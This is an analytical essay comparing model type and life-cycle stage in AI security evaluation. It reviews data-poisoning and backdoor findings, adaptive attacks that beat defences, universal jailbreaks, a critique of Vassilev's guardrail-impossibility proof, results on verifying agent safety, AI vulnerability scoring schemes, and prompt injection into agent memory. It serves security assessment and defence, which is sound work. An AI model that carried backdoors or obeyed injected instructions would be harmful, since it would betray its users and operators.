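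The claim that the life cycle weighs more can mean that reviewing its stages catches more compromises that would otherwise be missed than attacking the finished model does. A company could test this by having a separate team plant 100 compromises in copies of its systems. If 30 were found only by the review, 20 only by the attacks, 40 by both and 10 by neither, the life cycle would weigh more, by 30 to 20. But the result would depend on what the team planted, since a review is better at finding backdoors and attacks are better at finding models that are easy to fool. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

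The claim can also be about how long test results stay valid. Five of the six changes to the mail assistant in the earlier example required new tests, and all of them happened after release. An assessor therefore needs to know about the later stages of the life cycle to decide when to retest, but still needs to know the model type to choose the tests.

Finally, assessors can choose to give the life cycle a larger share of a risk score, but that choice needs its own evidence.

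### Four premises and three types of model

The argument for the life cycle has four premises:

1. Attackers can enter at every stage.
2. Some compromises escape tests of the finished model.
3. The tested model is often not the one that runs.
4. Attackers adapt after the test.

The conclusion is that an evaluation must follow the life cycle, whatever the model type. For each premise, the table lists one earlier finding per model type.

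| Premise | Classical model | Deep network | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry at every stage | One crafted training image raised a support vector machine's error rate from 2–5% to 15–20% | A backdoor from training made a network misread 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square | 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with up to 13 billion parameters |
| Escape from tests | The same poisoning shows up on any clean test set | A backdoor for digits raised the ordinary error rate by at most 0.17 points | Trying every three-token trigger would take about 32 years |
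| A different model runs | A malware detector's F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.33 over the years, although the model stayed the same | Compressing a network can activate hidden behaviour | 11 of 31 access points gave answers unlike those of the original weights |
| Adaptation | For 78% of test digits, a proof ruled out every attack within a set limit on a tree ensemble | Adaptive attacks broke 13 defences whose designers had tried such attacks themselves | Adaptive attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of 12 defences |

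Attackers can corrupt the training of all three types, but the findings in the top row do not cover every stage or show how hard it is for an attacker to gain access. The attacker in the stop-sign experiment ran the training, while a spammer only has to send mail to poison the company's filter.

The claim that compromises escape tests is strong for deep networks and LLMs, and the theorem on undetectable backdoors proves it for some networks. The claim is much weaker for a spam filter, because an assessor can read the weights and would notice a meaningless word with a weight of −5. Even when a compromise does escape tests of the model, a review of the life cycle stages may miss it too, as it probably would miss 250 poisoned documents in an LLM's training data.

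Whether the deployed model is the one that was tested depends more on the owner's habits than on the model type. The company can use a hash to check that its spam filter is unchanged, but it has no file to check for its rented LLM, and quantisation alone can change how an LLM behaves. The malware detector in the table stayed the same while the data it received drifted. Drift is also a reason to test repeatedly, but the premise doesn't mention it.

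Adaptation depends most on the model type. If an evaluator has proved that no change within a limit can fool a tree ensemble, an attacker gains nothing by adapting within that limit but may find a way around it. Nobody can offer a comparable proof for an LLM that accepts any text.

The argument is therefore strong for LLMs, fairly strong for deep networks and weak for a small classical model that nobody updates. Even if all four premises held for every system, they would show only that an evaluation has to cover the life cycle, and the model type could still matter more.

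### Vassilev's proof

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, Vassilev (2026) tries to show mathematically that attackers can always adapt. The paper argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails here include filters, trained refusals and any other mechanism that enforces a policy on prompts.

Let Π be the policy and Γ the set of prompts that it blocks. A checker *C* receives a statement *T* and a possible proof *p*. It returns 1 only if *T* is true and *p* is a proof that it can verify. The proof then has five steps:

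1. Γ is infinite. If it were finite, it would contain a longest prompt. Adding a harmless sentence about the weather to that prompt gives a longer one that the policy also blocks, which is a contradiction.
2. Choose a large number *n*. For a blocked prompt *x*, let *T* be the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. *T* is therefore true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
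3. Write a program that goes through blocked prompts and possible proofs in order of length. It outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of *T*, and then stops.
4. This program is short. It contains the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, and some code that does not depend on *n*. If the code takes 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits.
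5. If the program ever stopped, 10,020 bits would be enough to output a prompt that, according to an accepted proof, needs more than a million. That is impossible, so the program never stops. The checker therefore accepts no proof of *T* for any blocked prompt, although *T* is true for infinitely many of them.

This adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel had shown that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

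Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this does not follow from the five steps. The statement that the checker cannot prove is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, not whether the guardrails stop that prompt. Every prompt in the proof belongs to Γ, the set that the policy blocks, so the proof never produces a prompt that gets through. A filter that blocks everything would be useless, but it is a finite rule that no adversarial prompt can get past, and all five steps apply to it.

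Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. This limit makes the number of prompts finite, so in principle a table could list the right decision for each. Nobody could build that table, since 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts. Vassilev likewise writes that Earth does not have the resources to test every prompt. But this argument is about limited resources and does not depend on Gödel's results.

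Experiments give much better support for the claim that skilled attackers get past guardrails. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. This evidence covers only the systems attacked so far, whereas a valid proof would also cover future ones.

NIST, where Vassilev works, calls for replacing "one and done" security with a "continuous-monitor-and-update" approach in its announcement of the article. Red teams would constantly look for new adversarial prompts, developers would update the guardrails to stop them, and operators would prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

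The advice to update guardrails is sensible, but the theorem does not support it. An updated set of guardrails is still finite, so the theorem would still apply after every update. Updating is worthwhile only if it makes attacks harder to find, and a proof that an attack exists does not show how hard it is to find. The theorem applies equally to a system that the UK institute's experts broke in 10 minutes and one that took them more than seven hours, although that difference could determine whether an ordinary criminal succeeds.

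The result also applies only to systems that take open-ended prompts and hold information somebody wants to protect. Vassilev extends it to all such architectures, including future ones. But a spam filter does not answer requests, and an evaluator can check a small decision tree completely, so even if the proof were flawless, it would not show that every type of model needs continuous testing.

### Agents that run programs

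Two other 2026 impossibility papers do prove their claims, though about programs instead of prompts. In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) consider an agent made of a language model and a computer that runs the programs the model requests. They construct an agent that runs a program *p* and, only if *p* finishes, runs a dangerous program *q*. Predicting whether this agent is dangerous means predicting whether *p* will ever finish. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve for every program.

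An algorithm can answer the question if the agent's memory and running time have fixed limits, but Franco and Gershenson show that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems for tree ensembles and neural networks. They also prove that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so a company that tests each agent alone may miss a danger that arises when the agents exchange messages.

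*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper who must decide from a program's code whether to let it run. One example is a program that checks each even number above 2 and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted, holds that no such number exists. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so nobody can currently certify the program.

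If a rule prohibits an action, running a program will eventually reveal any violation, but no finite amount of watching can confirm that every safe program is safe. If a confidentiality rule requires a program to publish the same output whichever of two secrets it receives, no method can confirm every violation either. A time limit makes every rule checkable in principle, but checking some programs takes almost the whole limit.

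These are worst-case results. Pérez-Acle gives no probability of harm and does not claim that deployed agents fail. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the difficulty is not typical and comes from programs designed to cause it. A gatekeeper also does not have to judge every program correctly, because it can use a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. For example, the company could let its assistant run only twenty approved scripts, though this would also block many harmless programs.

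Both papers support the life-cycle view to some extent, because if no check before release can clear every safe program, somebody should watch the agent while it runs. But this argument for monitoring depends on the kind of system, since both proofs require an agent that can run arbitrary programs. An assistant that can only read, send and delete mail cannot run the programs in either proof, and the mail server can check each message against a rule such as "no attachments to outside addresses".

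### The case for putting the model type first

An assessor who knows that attackers can reach a system in operation still needs to know the type of model before she can choose the attacks to test and say how strong the evidence could become. She can get an exact answer for a single decision tree and may get a certificate that holds within a limit for a deep network, but for an LLM she can only count failed attacks.

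Good records also do not make a model resistant to attack. The normally trained CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 0.0%, although nobody tampered with it. Its developer could document the source of every image, sign every file and log every query, and an attacker could still make it misclassify images at will. A life-cycle review would reveal this weakness only if it required an adversarial test before release, and the assessor would have to choose a test suited to the model type.

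Security scores based on records can improve while the worst weakness remains. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) rates security controls from 0 to 3 using evidence such as dependency lists, scan reports and deployment settings, then applies fixed rules to estimate how feasible each attack technique is. Setting a group of controls to the highest rating lowered the total risk index from 324 to 266 for one open-source project and from 198 to 184 for another. The highest risk from any single technique stayed the same because that technique depended on controls outside the group, so the improvement might not hinder an attacker who needs only one technique.

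The type of model also affects the life cycle. RAND notes that its overview of an AI system does not necessarily apply in full to expert systems, which have no weights to steal. The 32-stage life cycle in the previous section applies only to LLM systems, and a company that rents its LLM has no access to the early stages.

Because the two are connected, there may be no single answer to how much each contributes. Suppose an attacker's success rates are as follows.

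| | Frozen after release | Updated often |
|---|---|---|
| Classical model | 2% | 12% |
| LLM | 8% | 60% |

Going from a frozen classical model to an LLM with frequent updates adds 58 percentage points. If the assessor adds the updates first and then changes the type, the life cycle accounts for 10 points and the type for 48. If the assessor changes the type first, the type accounts for 6 points and the life cycle for 52. The life cycle's share of the increase is therefore either 17% or 90%, depending on the order. Averaging the two orders, which is also a convention, attributes 31 points to the life cycle and 27 to the type.

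Supporters of the life-cycle view can reply that the life cycle already includes the choice of model type, because that choice is made at the design stage. This makes the claim that the life cycle matters more than the model type true by definition, so it no longer helps an assessor with one week for testing decide what to test.

### Expert surveys

No sound study seems to have measured how much weight the life cycle should have relative to the type of model. The closest is a survey in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton et al., 2021). It used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), in which experts compare two items at a time and rate how much more one matters than the other. The method converts their answers into weights that add up to 1. If an expert rates one of two items three times as important as the other, the weights are 0.75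 and 0.25. With three or more items, the method also checks whether the answers are consistent. For example, someone who rates A at three times B, and B at twice C, should rate A at about six times C.

Eight experts in security and machine learning answered questions such as which of two kinds of access is harder for an attacker to obtain. Their agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Bitton and colleagues call strong. The attacker's required knowledge and access counted for more than the attack's impact or success rate, so the attacks rated most severe were those that need little access, such as evading or copying a model by sending it queries. Poisoning scored relatively low despite its impact because the attacker must be able to write to the training data.

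This ranking is weak evidence for giving the operation stage more weight, mainly because the experts compared attackers' capabilities and never compared life-cycle stages with types of model. The eight experts could also agree and still be wrong, and the procedure required them to revise inconsistent answers. The low score for poisoning is a poor fit for LLMs, since anyone who buys a lapsed web domain may be able to add text to their training data.

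*A Novel Artificial General Intelligence Security Evaluation Scheme* (2024) applies AHP to LLMs but weighs four kinds of risk rather than life-cycle stages or model types. In its first example, network security scored 7.3 out of 10, model reliability 8.9, service security 9.1 and data security 4.8. The overall score was 5 because data security had a high weight. Equal weights would have given 7.5. One set of comparisons also failed the consistency check, so an algorithm changed the numbers until they passed, which meant they no longer exactly matched the experts' judgements.

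Larger surveys are possible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 areas of AI risk and how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 industries were to each. It did not compare the life cycle with the model type either, but a survey of that size could.

Huang, Halak and Kang criticise expert weights as subjective and hard to reproduce. Two assessors who apply their rules to the same evidence should get the same result. However, people still decide which controls count against which attacks, so the rules make those judgements visible and repeatable but don't show that the judgements are right.

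### How assigned weights can decide a ranking

Suppose an assessor rates two systems from 0 to 1. System A has a life-cycle risk of 0.8 and a model risk of 0.3, while system B scores 0.4 and 0.8. If the life cycle has weight *w* and the model 1 − *w*, the totals are

A: 0.8*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.3 + 0.5*w*

B: 0.4*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*) = 0.8 − 0.4*w*

A ranks as riskier only if 0.9*w* is greater than 0.5, so *w* has to exceed about 0.56.

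| Weight of the life cycle | System A | System B | Riskier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.64 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | B |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.56 | A |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.52 | A |

The systems are the same in every row. With AHP, even the smallest whole-number preference for the life cycle, 2 to 1, gives it a weight of 0.67 and puts A first. The consistency check would offer no protection, because a single comparison is always consistent. Small errors in the ratings can also change the ranking. If A's life-cycle risk were 0.7 instead of 0.8, B would rank as riskier even at a weight of 0.6. The assessor should therefore publish both ratings and the range of weights for which her ranking holds.

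Real scoring schemes also depend on chosen numbers. Version 0.8 of AIVSS, a scheme for AI agents from OWASP, starts from the flaw's CVSS score, the usual measure of how severe a software flaw is, from 0 to 10. It then adds part of the remaining distance to 10:

AIVSS = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

*B* is the CVSS score. *F* is the sum of ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1, including autonomy, access to tools, control through natural language and memory between sessions. *T* runs from 0.5 for a theoretical flaw to 1 for one that attackers already exploit, with 0.97 as the default. *M* is 1 without effective countermeasures, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

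Suppose a flaw in the mail assistant has a CVSS score of 6.0 and the factors add up to 5.5. Without countermeasures, the result is 6.0 + 4 × 0.55 × 0.97, or about 8.1, which raises the rating from medium to high. None of the ten factors covers the stage at which the attacker enters. They mostly describe what kind of system the agent is, but some, such as autonomy and access to tools, are also choices the company makes at deployment. The scheme therefore does not separate type from life cycle the way the example with A and B does.

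For flaws with strong countermeasures, *M* is 0.67. Since the part in brackets cannot exceed 10, these flaws cannot score above 6.7, and "high" starts at 7.0. If OWASP had chosen 0.70, the worst of them would rate as high. OWASP says that the designers chose the value by consensus and that it is provisional until real deployments provide data. It also warns that the scores rank flaws without measuring how far apart they are, so users should not average them or read much into a difference between 9.4 and 9.7.

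According to Starlog, a software blog, an earlier formula multiplied nine factors, including one for the life cycle, and then applied a multiplier for the model's complexity. Because the factors are multiplied, raising any one by 10% raises the result by 10%, so each factor's influence depends on how widely its allowed values range. Another early proposal, *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System AIVSS*, weighted ordinary security metrics at 0.25, AI-specific metrics at 0.45 and impact at 0.30. The same flaw could rank differently under each version.

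NIST has examined how well the CVSS version 3 equation captures its maintainers' expert opinion. A good match would show that the equation works as the maintainers intended, but they could still be wrong about which flaws cause the most harm.

Expert opinion can also differ from incident records. For the 2026 edition of its list of LLM risks, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, but it gave practitioners' votes roughly 75% of the weight, as Cyber Security News reports. Prompt injection ranked first again despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. It might have ranked lower if incidents had counted for more, but the list would not necessarily have been better, because a company whose assistant leaks a file may never find out that an injected instruction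 caused it.

### Three systems ranked

Whether the model type or the life cycle matters more is easier to settle for a particular system than in general. For example, a smoke alarm might use a decision tree with 16 leaves, stored in memory that nobody can rewrite, to decide from its sensor readings whether to sound. The model type matters more here. An assessor can read the whole tree and calculate the smallest change in the readings that would silence the alarm. That result stays valid as long as the sensors work as they did in the test. The assessor still has to confirm that the factory installed the right tree and find out how the sensors age, but these checks are small. If the maker could update the alarm remotely, anyone who took over the update server could replace the tree, and the life cycle would matter much more.

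For an image network that its owner retrains every week, the life cycle matters more than the model type, because a thorough test covers only one of the year's 52 versions. If each retraining had an independent 2% chance of introducing a serious weakness, the chance of at least one during the year would be about 65%. The owner should check new training data, run automated attacks on every version and hold back any version whose robust accuracy drops. The attacks still have to suit a deep network. If a year of records showed that robust accuracy hardly changed from week to week, the owner could reasonably spend less on repeating the same tests and more on finding a stronger attack.

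The life cycle also comes first for an LLM agent with memory, but here that is because of the model type. Any text the agent reads may enter its memory and change how it behaves later, so attackers can alter the system by using it. A test with an empty memory covers the agent only as it is before use. No proof covers its response to every possible text, so the company cannot rely on a result from before release. The company should first limit what the agent can do without approval, then monitor what enters the memory and keep clean copies to restore. If it wiped the memory after every conversation and kept the same model version, test results would stay valid longer, and the company should then spend a larger share of its budget on thorough injection tests.
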